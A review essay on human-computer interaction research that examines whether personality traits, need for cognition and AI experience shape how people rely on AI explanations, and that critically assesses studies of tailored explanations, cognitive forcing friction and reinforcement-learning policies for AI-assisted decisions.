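General attitudes to AI may add little once a person has seen the advice itself. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, people who trusted AI more in general also trusted the particular advice more (a standardised coefficient of 0.20) and were more inclined to rely on it (0.23). Both coefficients fell to about 0.05 when the researchers controlled for how participants had judged the advice, including its quality, its safety and whether it acknowledged risks. General trust therefore seems to work largely by influencing how people judge specific advice. Propensity to trust other people also changed how strongly safety concerns affected trust, but the interaction was too small (0.056) to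 be of much use to a designer. The study measured whether people intended to rely on the advice, not whether they did.

Intentions and stated trust can differ from behaviour, even in large samples. Among the 407 participants in *Personalized to Persuade*, those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly relied more on the assistant without trusting it more. A designer using a trust questionnaire to find the people most likely to follow an AI would have missed these participants.

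Need for cognition has a more obvious connection with explanations than the Big Five do, because reading an explanation takes effort. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of presenting the same language model reasoning to 204 people. One was text with headings and bullet points. The other was a graph with premises and conclusions in boxes and lines showing which statements supported or contradicted others. Participants answered each of 15 questions before and after seeing the AI's reasoning, which led to a wrong answer on five of them. Some participants worked on verbal logic puzzles and others on visual patterns.

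Graphs reduced over-reliance more among people high in need for cognition than among others, but they also increased under-reliance more in this group. The first difference was about twice as large as the second, but the AI was right twice as often as it was wrong, so the two cancelled out. Need for cognition therefore did not significantly change the effect of graphs on appropriate reliance overall. This is the pattern to expect if graphs made these people more sceptical in general without making them better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

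The researchers also split participants at the median for need for cognition. In the verbal puzzles, graphs lowered over-reliance by about 20 percentage points in the high group and had no reliable effect in the low group. The researchers offered this split only as description, not as a test of the difference between the groups, so it doesn't establish that only people who enjoy thinking should get graphs.

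The type of task mattered much more. Graphs reduced over-reliance by 14 percentage points on average in verbal puzzles, but reduced appropriate reliance by nearly 17 points in visual ones, probably because participants had to translate pictures into abstract statements and back. A designer who knew nothing about the users could show graphs for verbal problems and text for visual ones. Asking users what they wanted would have led to the opposite choice, since participants were more satisfied with graphs in the visual task and less satisfied in the verbal one.

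Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested whether need for cognition affected how people responded to four styles of explanation. Their 288 participants decided on eight loan applications. Some saw similar past cases, others the weight of each fact about the applicant, others the rule the AI had applied, and others what would have had to be different for the AI to decide the other way. The rest saw no explanation, or no AI at all.

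People low and high in need for cognition were about equally accurate and found the task about equally demanding. The accuracy estimate was precise enough to be informative. If people had about a 50% chance of getting a typical decision right, high scorers were somewhere between 4 percentage points less accurate and 6 points more accurate than low scorers. Cau and Spano had also expected people low in need for cognition to look at the AI's prediction before its explanation, but both groups ranked the explanation as more important. Their main test compared the two groups across all the explanation styles together, so different styles might still suit different groups.

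Earlier results on need for cognition conflict too. Cau and Spano describe two experiments by Millecamp and colleagues on music recommendations. In the first, where users had to open the explanations themselves, explanations made people low in need for cognition more confident about their playlists and people high in it less confident. There was no such effect in the second, where the explanations were always visible. People who dislike mental effort may differ from others mainly in whether they ask for an explanation, and less in how they use one that is already on the screen.

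Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, had people guess geographical locations with an AI's help to study when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Openness, a Big Five trait, and experience both changed how well different forms of explanation produced this advantage. Nimmo and colleagues could not have found this sort of interaction, which concerns performance instead of agreement or stated trust. Farmer and Ho suggest tailoring explanations to these characteristics, though a rule for doing so would still have to work better than giving everyone the best single form.

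Experience, which isn't a personality trait, comes up repeatedly in these studies. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people switched to an AI's answer after seeing different explanations. Among people who saw text explanations, those without experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73 per cent) as when it was right (77 per cent). Experienced people switched in 37 per cent of cases when it was wrong and 51 per cent when it was right. With bar charts, however, experienced people switched more often when the AI was wrong (59 per cent) than when it was right (53 per cent). In Khadar and colleagues' study, participants with more machine-learning experience more often wrote that they leaned towards the AI's opinion, with correlations of about 0.3. Experience is easier to ask about than personality, and it changes as people use a system.

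### Are users alike, or are the measurements too crude?

Nimmo and colleagues suggest that researchers study personal characteristics partly because it is convenient. Recruitment platforms supply age and gender automatically, personality questionnaires are short, and earlier papers set a precedent. When an explanation works for some people and not for others, researchers can easily point to characteristics as the reason. Nimmo and colleagues also object that tailoring explanations would require users to fill in a questionnaire, which seems worthwhile only for a system they use regularly, and that nobody yet knows what to change for a given type of person. Even knowing that age affects understanding, a designer can't tell how an explanation for older users should look. Nimmo and colleagues would prefer researchers to start with larger differences, such as those between data scientists, specialists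 in the subject and regulators.

Khadar and colleagues reply that the inconsistent findings are a measurement problem. Researchers use different tasks, write their own questions and observe people for only half an hour, using a system they will never use again. Khadar and colleagues propose standard tests, longer studies and records of how people use explanations day to day. Their proposal would shift attention from fixed traits to behaviour that can change from one decision to the next, so it is only partly a defence of personality research.

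One study used a 44-item personality questionnaire in place of a ten-item one, and its linear models still showed no effect of personality. More precise questionnaires alone are therefore unlikely to reveal large effects. There is more room to improve how outcomes are measured, since eight decisions per person are too few to show reliably who follows an AI wisely.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes three experiments on persuasion in which participants also completed a questionnaire about their susceptibility to it. In each experiment alone, the scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to the results. When the researchers pooled all three, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a persuasion success rate 3.9 percentage points higher. Need for cognition accounted for most of this association, as people who enjoy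 thinking were harder to persuade. Of the questionnaire's ten parts, need for cognition was also the only one that still predicted changes in confidence after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

An effect of that size partly supports both sides. Khadar and colleagues are right that a null result from 149 people doesn't show that traits are irrelevant. But if four percentage points per standard deviation is typical, people with quite different traits will behave in much the same way, as Nimmo and colleagues suggested. A designer who sorts users by such a trait will then misjudge many of them.

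Khadar and colleagues also point out that the positive results come mostly from music recommendation and tutoring, where explanations help people learn how a system works, while the null results come mostly from tasks where people must decide whether to accept an AI's judgment. A trait that matters when a student has time to study an explanation may therefore do little to predict whether a doctor will notice that an AI has misdiagnosed a mole.

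## What happened when explanations were tailored to the person?

Researchers have gone furthest in fitting explanations to a person's traits in the field of tutoring. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (explainable AI), Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) worked with a program that teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which require finding values that meet several conditions at once, as in a sudoku. Students practise on a diagram while the program records what they do. When their actions resemble those of earlier students who learned little, it gives them a hint, for example to reset the problem less often.

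Conati and colleagues added explanations of these hints. A button below each hint opened the first of six pages of text and diagrams explaining why the program predicted that the student would learn little and how it chose the hint. Of 72 students, 25 never received a hint because the program classified them as learning well. Of the other 47, 30 could open explanations and 17 got only hints.

### Which students gained from explained hints

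On average, explanations made no detectable difference to learning. The researchers tested students before and after the session and calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved. The average was 45 per cent for students with hints alone and 49 per cent for those who opened the explanations (p = 0.7).

However, less conscientious students learned more with explanations than without, while more conscientious students learned less (p = 0.035 for the interaction). This is a crossover interaction, the pattern that would justify tailoring. Conati and colleagues suspected that less conscientious students need a reason to follow a hint, which conscientious students do anyway. They proposed that the program should offer explanations to the less conscientious students and perhaps withhold them from the rest.

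The evidence for this rule is weak. Conati and colleagues tested 11 characteristics, one at a time, for such an effect on learning, and only conscientiousness reached significance. Even if none of the 11 mattered, there would be roughly a 43 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The analysis also left out six students who could have opened the explanations but never did. The researchers couldn't remove the equivalent students from the group that received only hints, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

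Students with a high need for cognition looked at the explanations for longer, according to eye-tracking data. Students who opened the explanations looked at them for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, but individual averages ranged from under a second to 140 seconds. Need for cognition did not significantly change how much the explanations helped students learn.

Reading ability, which isn't a personality trait, produced a clearer crossover. With explanations, strong readers found the hints less confusing and weak readers found them more confusing (p = 0.0016). The pages contained a lot of text, which would explain the difference. Shorter pages with more pictures might suit both groups and would be simpler than tailoring.

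### A redesign for students who skip explanations

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) combined the results for need for cognition and conscientiousness. Students low in need for cognition tended to neglect explanations, and students low in conscientiousness seemed to learn from them. Students low in both might therefore gain the most from being pushed to read the explanations.

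The redesigned program automatically opened the first page of the explanation beside the hint. If a student closed the explanations within 27 seconds, a box appeared with a description of why they were useful and a prompt to confirm that the student really wanted to leave. The researchers chose 27 seconds because it was the median time that students high in need for cognition had spent on the explanations in the earlier experiment.

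Bahel and colleagues recruited only students who scored below the earlier medians on both traits, which shrank the pool of eligible students by 70 per cent. They gave the redesigned version to 23 students and the original to 16. Three students in the first group never received a hint, so they compared 20 students with 16.

The redesign increased attention to the explanations. Students looked at them for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds with the original version. Fourteen of the 20 students with the redesign chose to view further pages, compared with three of the 16 with the original. Automatic opening probably caused most of the increase. Ten students saw the box that asked them to stay, and seven of them dismissed it. Four of those seven had previously spent more than 27 seconds on the explanations, so they may have had little left to read.

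Students with the redesigned version also agreed more strongly that they understood why they were getting hints in general (p = 0.04). The difference for specific hints was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Both measures were students' own ratings of their understanding, not tests of it.

Students achieved about 70 per cent of the possible improvement in learning with the redesign and about 20 per cent with the original, a very large difference of 2.9 standard deviations. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where students who opened the explanations learned hardly more than students who had none. Across both groups in the second experiment, attention to the explanations correlated with learning at 0.5, but the two students with the original version who studied the later pages longest learned very little. An effect this large from only 34 students needs to be replicated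 before anyone relies on it.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that tailoring works, because no student high in either trait used the redesigned version. If those students would also learn more from it, everybody should get it. Some of the reasons students gave for ignoring the original explanations suggest that the redesign could help everybody. Of nine who never opened them, three hadn't noticed the button, which a better layout could fix for students of any personality. Four saw no need for an explanation, and two wanted to concentrate on the exercise.

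The earlier crossover implies that highly conscientious students would instead learn less if the program pushed explanations at them. Testing this would require trying the same two versions with a group of conscientious students. *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, by Conati, Verbert and colleagues, identifies this harm as a problem that still needs investigation.

Bahel and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that tested explanations tailored to individual characteristics. Hostetter and colleagues gave students a one-sentence reason for each suggestion from a program that teaches probability. They worded the reasons differently for students who cared most about learning than for those who wanted to finish efficiently, and learning improved. Millecamp and colleagues tailored explanations of song recommendations to three characteristics, including need for cognition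 and openness. They mainly found differences in preference. People with little musical expertise preferred text alone, and people low in openness preferred explanations with graphs.

The tutoring experiments didn't measure whether students could recognise a bad hint. In an earlier evaluation, the program was 84 per cent accurate at distinguishing students who were learning well from those who weren't, so it probably gave some hints to students who didn't need them. Students who read explanations trusted the hints more, which is desirable only to the extent that the hints are reliable.

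### A driving simulation that adapted to its users

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, directly measured how often people accepted wrong advice. Participants guided a simulated self-driving car through a city on a seven-by-seven grid. At each junction, they chose a direction using a small map and a suggestion from a digital assistant. Roadblocks left a single best route to the goal, and a wrong turn meant a U-turn or a long detour.

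The assistant explained each suggestion with a sentence, a feature-importance map (a picture of the road ahead with the relevant parts highlighted) or a decision tree (a flowchart of true-or-false checks that led to the suggested direction). About 30 per cent of suggestions gave the wrong direction, and the explanations for these relied on something irrelevant, for example that the car should go straight on because it hadn't rained the night before. The researchers told participants in advance that such reasons were a sign of a mistake.

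In the first experiment, 30 people made three journeys with each type of explanation. They preferred sentences to maps and maps to decision trees. They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with maps. Decision trees took the longest to read, but people using them were the least likely to make several mistakes in a row. Silva and colleagues thought a tree made it easier to see what had gone wrong last time.

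Some participants disagreed strongly with the majority about which explanations they liked. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) therefore concluded in an early report on this research, *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, that giving everyone the majority's favourite would be inappropriate. That is a reasonable argument about satisfaction, but it has little bearing on how well people make decisions, because when Silva and colleagues grouped people by their favourite explanation, they found no sign that people performed best with the type they liked.

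For the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the researchers built a system that chose the type of explanation at each junction. It kept two records for every user. After each junction, the user said whether they would like more explanations of the type they had just seen, which gave a count of yes and no answers. The system also counted right turns and mistakes with each type. It turned each record into a penalty:

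penalty = bad results × (all results ÷ good results)

It then divided the penalties by the number of types with at least one bad result and converted them into probabilities using the softmax function, so that types with lower penalties got higher probabilities.

Suppose a user has seen each type of explanation ten times and has made two mistakes with sentences, five with maps and four with decision trees. The penalties are 2.5, 10 and 6.7, respectively. If the system considered only performance, it would show this user a sentence 75 per cent of the time, a tree 19 per cent and a map 6 per cent. But suppose the same user said no to sentences four times, to maps once and to trees five times. If the system considered only preferences, it would show a map 83 per cent of the time.

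To balance the two, the system favoured the explanations a user liked unless the user seemed about to go wrong, when it favoured those that had worked for them. It used a neural network to predict which way the user would turn next. If the network gave the right direction an 80 per cent probability, preferences got a weight of 0.8 and performance a weight of 0.2, and the example user would most likely see a map (67 per cent). If it gave a wrong direction an 80 per cent probability, the weights were reversed, and the user would most likely see a sentence (63 per cent).

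Each participant made three journeys with the balanced strategy and three with one alternative.

| Alternative to the balanced strategy | Participants | Wrong suggestions accepted | Extra steps beyond the best route | Preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow preferences only | 12 | fewer with balanced (p = 0.02) | fewer with balanced (p = 0.04) | no clear difference (p = 0.12) |
| Choose at random | 12 | fewer with balanced (p = 0.03) | no clear difference (p = 0.15) | balanced preferred (p = 0.04) |
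| Follow performance only | 24 | no clear difference (p = 0.15) | no clear difference (p = 0.31) | no clear difference (p = 0.96) |
| Give everyone sentences | 12 | no clear difference (p = 0.87) | no clear difference (p = 0.38) | no clear difference (p = 0.83) |

Giving people the explanations they preferred led them to accept more wrong suggestions than the balanced strategy did, and their routes were longer. Routes also grow longer when users reject good advice, so the extra over-reliance wasn't offset by less under-reliance. However, these results come from only 12 people, and the researchers ran 20 tests across the four comparisons. Five were significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with about one expected by chance.

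In the last row, the balanced strategy did not do detectably better than giving everyone sentences. This comparison matters most for the case for tailoring, because sentences were the best single interface in the first experiment. Silva and colleagues were optimistic about the result. They argued that a designer in a new field won't know which explanation is best, and that the balanced strategy could match the best one without a separate study to identify it.

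Twelve people are too few to establish that the two strategies are equally good. With that many, the comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so the balanced strategy could be noticeably better or worse than giving everyone sentences. The system also still relied on separate studies, because the network that predicted users' turns learned from data collected in pilot studies and the first experiment.

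A more basic problem is that the balanced strategy requires knowing the right turn at every junction to detect when the user is about to make a mistake. A real navigation assistant with that knowledge would simply recommend the right turn. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such information may be hard to obtain outside a simulation. Real mistakes are also harder to recognise than the ones they planted, because a faulty AI seldom gives a reason as clearly irrelevant as the weather for turning left.

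The system adapted only to users' behaviour. A user who kept making mistakes with maps saw fewer maps, regardless of their personality or disposition to trust. Participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire, but the researchers used the scores only as possible control variables. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a designer could have picked the right explanation from a personality test.

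### Choosing explanations from a personality test

A few small studies have tried to tailor explanations to the person. In *Exploring Personality-Driven Personalization in XAI*, Li, Yang and Wang (2024) trained a neural network to predict from answers to 20 personality questions whether a person would prefer text, a decision tree or a diagram called a factor graph. They had data from only 11 people to train it, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns. Their survey also paired text only with a high-risk loan applicant and decision trees only with a low-risk one, so people may have been reacting to the applicant as well as the explanation.

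Six other people then played a navigation game in which they chose among three paths at each of three checkpoints. Three got advice with their favourite type of explanation and followed the advice in seven of nine choices, or 78 per cent. The other three got their least favourite type and followed the advice in four of nine, or 44 per cent. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, even if all the choices were independent.

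Li and colleagues saw the higher figure as a sign of greater trust, but players had no reason to trust the advice. The system recommended a path at random, and the researchers told players that it was right only a third of the time. All three paths also had the same expected duration of 15 minutes, so even if the favourite explanations did make people more compliant, following the advice would not have saved them time on average.

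In the University of Waterloo thesis *User-specific explanations of AI systems attuned to psychological profiles*, Chambers (2023) developed rules that selected an explanation based on a user's neuroticism, extraversion and anxiety about AI. The options included a chart of the main factors, a flowchart, plain text and no explanation. Chambers tested whether the rules picked the explanations that participants preferred in scenarios such as airport security and business loans. Because this test measured only how well the rules predicted preferences, even a perfect match wouldn't show that the selected explanations help anxious or sociable people notice more of an AI's errors.

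Larger experiments with conversational AI give little reason to expect this kind of matching to affect decisions strongly. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested 240 participants and found that fitting an AI's style to the user's personality did not reliably change how people ranked three stocks. In *Personalized to Persuade*, explanations framed around a person's work or hobbies did not detectably change how much people relied on the AI.

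### Explanations people like and explanations that help them

In the driving experiment, users said yes to more of their explanations when the strategy followed their preferences, but they also accepted more wrong advice. This suggests a risk in relying on preferences, which are tempting to use because people can state them in a second, while measuring how well people catch an AI's errors takes many decisions.

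*Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023) found a similar conflict at Delft University of Technology. Sixty participants had eight minutes to rescue injured people in a computer game with a software partner that made suggestions. In one version, the partner gave more reasons for its suggestions whenever the player's score fell behind a predicted level. These players were more satisfied with the explanations than players who received a random selection of reasons (4.23 against 3.74), but they scored fewer points on average (19.2 against 25.0). The researchers think this was probably because struggling players had the most to read in the limited time.

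In another version, the partner estimated trust from how many suggestions the player had followed, and gave more reasons when the estimate fell. Players of this version reported more trust than the comparison group, but their scores did not change significantly. Players whose partner adapted to their workload also reported more trust, so it isn't clear that matching explanations to trust raised it. *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust* (Vogel, 2022) tested the same kind of partner in a smaller experiment with 26 people and found no difference in trust or score. The partner's estimates of trust correlated at only 0.19 with people's questionnaire answers. Someone may ignore a suggestion because they distrust the partner or because they have noticed that the suggestion is poor. A partner that gives more reasons in both cases could talk a player out of a correct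 objection.

Useful explanations can also be unpopular. Students who used the redesigned tutoring program learned much more than those who used the original. They also tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, though these differences weren't significant. In the driving simulation, people liked decision trees least but repeated their mistakes least often when using them. This may be partly because short explanations are pleasant to use, while finding the flaw in a line of reasoning takes time and effort.

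Users sometimes prefer the more effective explanation and sometimes don't, so designers can't rely on preference to choose one. In the driving simulation, sentences were the most popular explanations and were better than maps at keeping people from accepting wrong advice. Conati and colleagues describe two more examples from recommender systems. People at a conference preferred pictures to text as explanations of whom to meet, but the type they preferred wasn't always the most effective. In another experiment, explanations that mentioned only the features a person cared about made people happier with the explanations but no happier with the items recommended.

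What people say they like may also depend on when they are asked. During their journeys, participants in the driving experiment approved of more explanations when the system followed their preferences. When the researchers asked afterwards how well the system had suited them, that strategy seemed to do worse than the balanced one, although with 12 people the difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants who asked for fewer decision trees kept seeing them, but didn't complain that the system had ignored their wishes as long as they were making progress towards the goal.

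## Should people who dislike effortful thinking get more friction?

An explanation helps only people who work through it. In the tutoring experiments, students low in need for cognition tended to skip explanations, and they might also accept an AI's advice without checking it. Friction makes thinking harder to avoid, so a designer might give these users more of it than other users. Zana Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos at Harvard University have tested parts of this idea with different colleagues. They first gave everyone the same kinds of friction and later used different rules for people low and high in need for cognition.

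### How cognitive forcing works

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. Doctors often misdiagnose patients because they are biased or combine the facts badly, even when they have the knowledge they need. Some therefore use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

The usual justification is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast thinking by rules of thumb from slow, analytical thinking. Fast thinking takes little effort and is usually good enough. On this view, people follow or ignore an AI adviser based on a general opinion of how good it is, and seldom examine each recommendation. Explanations can make this worse, because an AI that gives reasons seems competent.

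Friction can interrupt the habit in several ways. Users who have to answer first can compare their answer with the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look more closely. Users who have to wait for the advice may form a guess in the meantime and then check whether the explanation supports it. Users who have to ask for the advice may pay more attention to it, and they avoid the irritation people can feel when unsolicited advice contradicts them.

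*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers another account, in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. On this account, friction works by changing the effort involved. Someone who has already answered the question has done much of the work, so accepting the AI's answer without checking it saves them less.

The two accounts suggest different remedies for people who dislike effortful thinking. If these users accept advice out of habit, a firmer interruption should help them. If they accept it because checking is too much trouble, a designer could instead make the advice easier to check.

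### An experiment with meals

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these three kinds of friction on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so someone guessing would get the first right about 10 per cent of the time and both right about 1 per cent of the time.

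A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and listed four replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient low in them.

Some designs showed participants this advice immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The designs with friction made participants answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it. Another design offered no AI, and each participant tried two of the designs.

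When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice found the real source of carbohydrates only 8 per cent of the time. Friction raised this to 27 per cent, but people without any AI reached 49 per cent on the same questions. Friction recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. It also reduced over-reliance, measured as agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient, from 64 to 48 per cent.

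Across all questions, however, friction made no detectable difference. People found the source 57 per cent of the time with friction and 56 per cent without, and gave completely right answers 33 per cent of the time with friction and 35 per cent without. These averages imply that friction lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. This loss was much smaller than the gain when the AI was wrong, so friction helped people tell good advice from bad. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the losses cancelled most of the benefit.

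### Who gained from the friction?

Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants at the median on a four-item questionnaire about need for cognition. They were looking for an intervention-generated inequality, which arises when an improvement mostly benefits people already better off and so widens the gap, even if everyone gains. Here the better-off group was people high in need for cognition, who gave completely right answers 44 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the rest.

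| | High group, immediate advice | High group, friction | Low group, immediate advice | Low group, friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: whole answer right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| AI wrong: found the source of carbohydrates | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| All questions: whole answer right | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
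| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

When the AI was wrong, friction significantly increased the share of completely right answers in the high group (p = 0.002) but not in the low group. Both groups became significantly better at finding the source of carbohydrates. With friction, only the high group trusted the AI less and was less keen to use the system.

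Buçinca and colleagues concluded that friction mostly benefited people high in need for cognition. But they analysed the two groups separately and reported no test of the difference between them. The gain in completely right answers was nine percentage points in the high group and three in the low group. Judging by the published statistics, this six-point gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. For finding the source, the gains were 21 and 17 points, and the gap is half its standard error. The difference in how much the groups liked friction has better support (p ≈ 0.05 by the same calculation).

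The low group also seems to have fallen behind when choosing a replacement ingredient. With friction, it was nearly as good as the high group at noticing that the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Among people who noticed, however, roughly 38 per cent of the high group and 23 per cent of the low group then chose the best replacement. The AI's list of replacements didn't help, because it was for the wrong ingredient. Making people think harder about whether to accept the advice would do little for a user who has already rejected it and doesn't know what to do instead.

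Cau and Spano considered whether differences between people low and high in need for cognition appear only when an interface forces them to think. In their loan experiment, which had no friction, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the meal experiment, though, the high group was already far ahead when everyone saw the advice immediately (44 per cent against 25), so friction didn't create the gap.

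### The case for stricter friction

Buçinca and colleagues suggested that people low in need for cognition might benefit more from stricter friction and still accept it. There is some evidence that they would accept it, since this group liked the systems with friction about as much as those without. The claim that they would benefit more is a guess, because the experiment didn't test a stricter version, and the three kinds of friction it did test produced no detectable differences in performance.

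The low group's results give some reason for caution. Its share of completely right answers rose by three points when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply a fall of about six points when the AI was right. Either change could be due to chance. If they are real, stricter friction could easily make these users less accurate overall, because most of the advice they get is good.

The low group also had less over-reliance to correct. With immediate advice, it followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 50 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent in the high group. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) nevertheless cites this experiment for the claim that people low in need for cognition over-rely more. The low group made more errors of its own, picking an ingredient that was neither right nor the AI's suggestion 38 per cent of the time, compared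 with 16 per cent in the high group.

The sample may also have left out some of the people for whom stricter friction would matter most. Of the 260 people recruited, the researchers excluded 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but some of the 49 may have been ordinary users who dislike effortful thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues also proposed using friction only on the few questions where it is likely to improve the decision. The system would consider both the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition to predict which questions those are.

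### Learning which help to give

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind, described in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. "Offline" means that the program learned from existing data instead of experimenting on users.

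Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is obese and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Pilates and tai chi suit him better than running and rope skipping, which don't improve flexibility. When the AI recommended the wrong set, it gave a reason that was true but irrelevant, such as that running would let him exercise as intensely as he could.

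The system described each situation, or state, by five features.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| User's need for cognition | low or high |
| What makes one set better | intensity, goal, medical condition or safety |
| AI's recommendation | right or wrong |
| User's record so far on questions of this type | low or high |
| User's score on three opening questions without help | low or high |

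This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each state, the system could give no help, show an explanation alone, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer both on request. An explanation alone also adds friction, because the user has to work out which answer it supports.

The reward for each question combined two goals:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 if not. Similarly, d is 1 if the user later answers a test question of the same type correctly without help, and 0 if not. The weight λ sets the balance between immediate accuracy and learning.

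The program kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect from giving help a in state s. It went through the data question by question and adjusted the estimate each time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the difference between the outcome just observed and the program's previous estimate. The observed outcome is the reward r plus the value of the best help in the next state, s′. The discount factor γ sets how much that future value counts, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

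To learn a policy for accuracy, the researchers set λ and γ to 0, so only the current answer counted. Suppose a user sees an explanation alone, answers wrongly, but later gets the test question right. The reward is 0. If the old estimate was 0.50 and α is 0.1, the new one is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.50) = 0.45. With these settings, the estimate moves towards the share of right answers people gave with that kind of help, and the policy picks the kind with the highest share.

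To train a policy that promotes learning, the researchers set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99. The same user now earns a reward of 1. The estimates are larger because they add up the rewards from many later questions. If the old estimate was 6.0 and the best option in the next state is worth 6.2, the new estimate is 6.0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 6.2 − 6.0), or about 6.11. The wrong answer that counted against the explanation in the other policy therefore raises its estimate here.

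The 142 participants each answered 24 questions, with the kind of help assigned largely at random. This gave 3,408 answers across 256 combinations of state and help, or about 13 per combination. With so few, chance could easily determine which kind of help appeared best in a particular state.

### Did the trait change the best policy?

To test whether need for cognition affected the policies, the researchers shuffled the labels "low" and "high" among participants 1,000 times and learned new policies each time. For learning, the two groups' real policies differed more than nearly all of the shuffled ones (p = 0.002). The low group's policy used explanations alone and advice on request more often, which left more of the thinking to these users, as the proposal for stricter friction would predict.

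The difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant (p = 0.10). Both policies mostly showed a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. The main exception was that the low group's policy also offered advice on request in some states when the AI was wrong. This may be because people low in need for cognition seldom asked for advice, so for most of them, advice on request was much the same as no advice. When they could ask, they did so only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people high in need for cognition.

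This may help explain the meal experiment, in which one of the three kinds of friction was a button that revealed the advice. If the low group seldom clicked it there either, the button reduced over-reliance simply by hiding the AI's mistakes, and it would have hidden the good advice too.

### Testing the policies

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in two new experiments. In the first, 316 people got the accuracy policy, the learning policy, or a recommendation and explanation on every question. The second, with 964 people, added explanations alone on every question, randomly chosen help, and a policy that aimed for both accuracy and learning. They measured learning with questions that participants answered without help before and after the main task.

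| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: accuracy policy against always showing the recommendation and explanation | policy better in both groups | policy better in both groups |
| Learning: learning policy against accuracy policy, low group | learning policy better (p = 0.02) | no detectable difference |
| Learning: learning policy against accuracy policy, high group | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |
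| Learning: learning policy against always showing the recommendation and explanation | no detectable difference in either group | no detectable difference in either group |

In the first experiment, the high group got 75 per cent of answers right with its accuracy policy, while the AI alone got 71 per cent. In the second, the low group got 77 per cent right with its accuracy policy, while the AI alone got 73 per cent. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, so these results are unusually good.

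The learning policy's one success was that the low group learned more with it than with the accuracy policy, which often gave no help at all. But they didn't learn detectably more than when they were shown the recommendation and explanation every time (estimated difference 0.06 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.48). The researchers think the advantage over the accuracy policy may have disappeared in the second experiment because participants had 15 practice questions instead of 21, and so less opportunity to learn.

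In the first experiment, the low group also trusted the AI more under the learning policy than under constant recommendations, which fits the suggestion that these users would accept more demanding help. The second experiment found no such difference.

In the second experiment, participants low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations (p = 0.04), but they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes (p = 0.04). The learning result is tentative because the comparison across all six conditions showed no significant effect on learning. The two results would make sense together, though, because someone can learn a fact about running from a true but irrelevant explanation and still make the wrong choice for Daniel because of it. Thinking hard about an explanation helps people avoid the AI's mistakes only if they have enough information to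 discover them.

### What the experiments show about the trait

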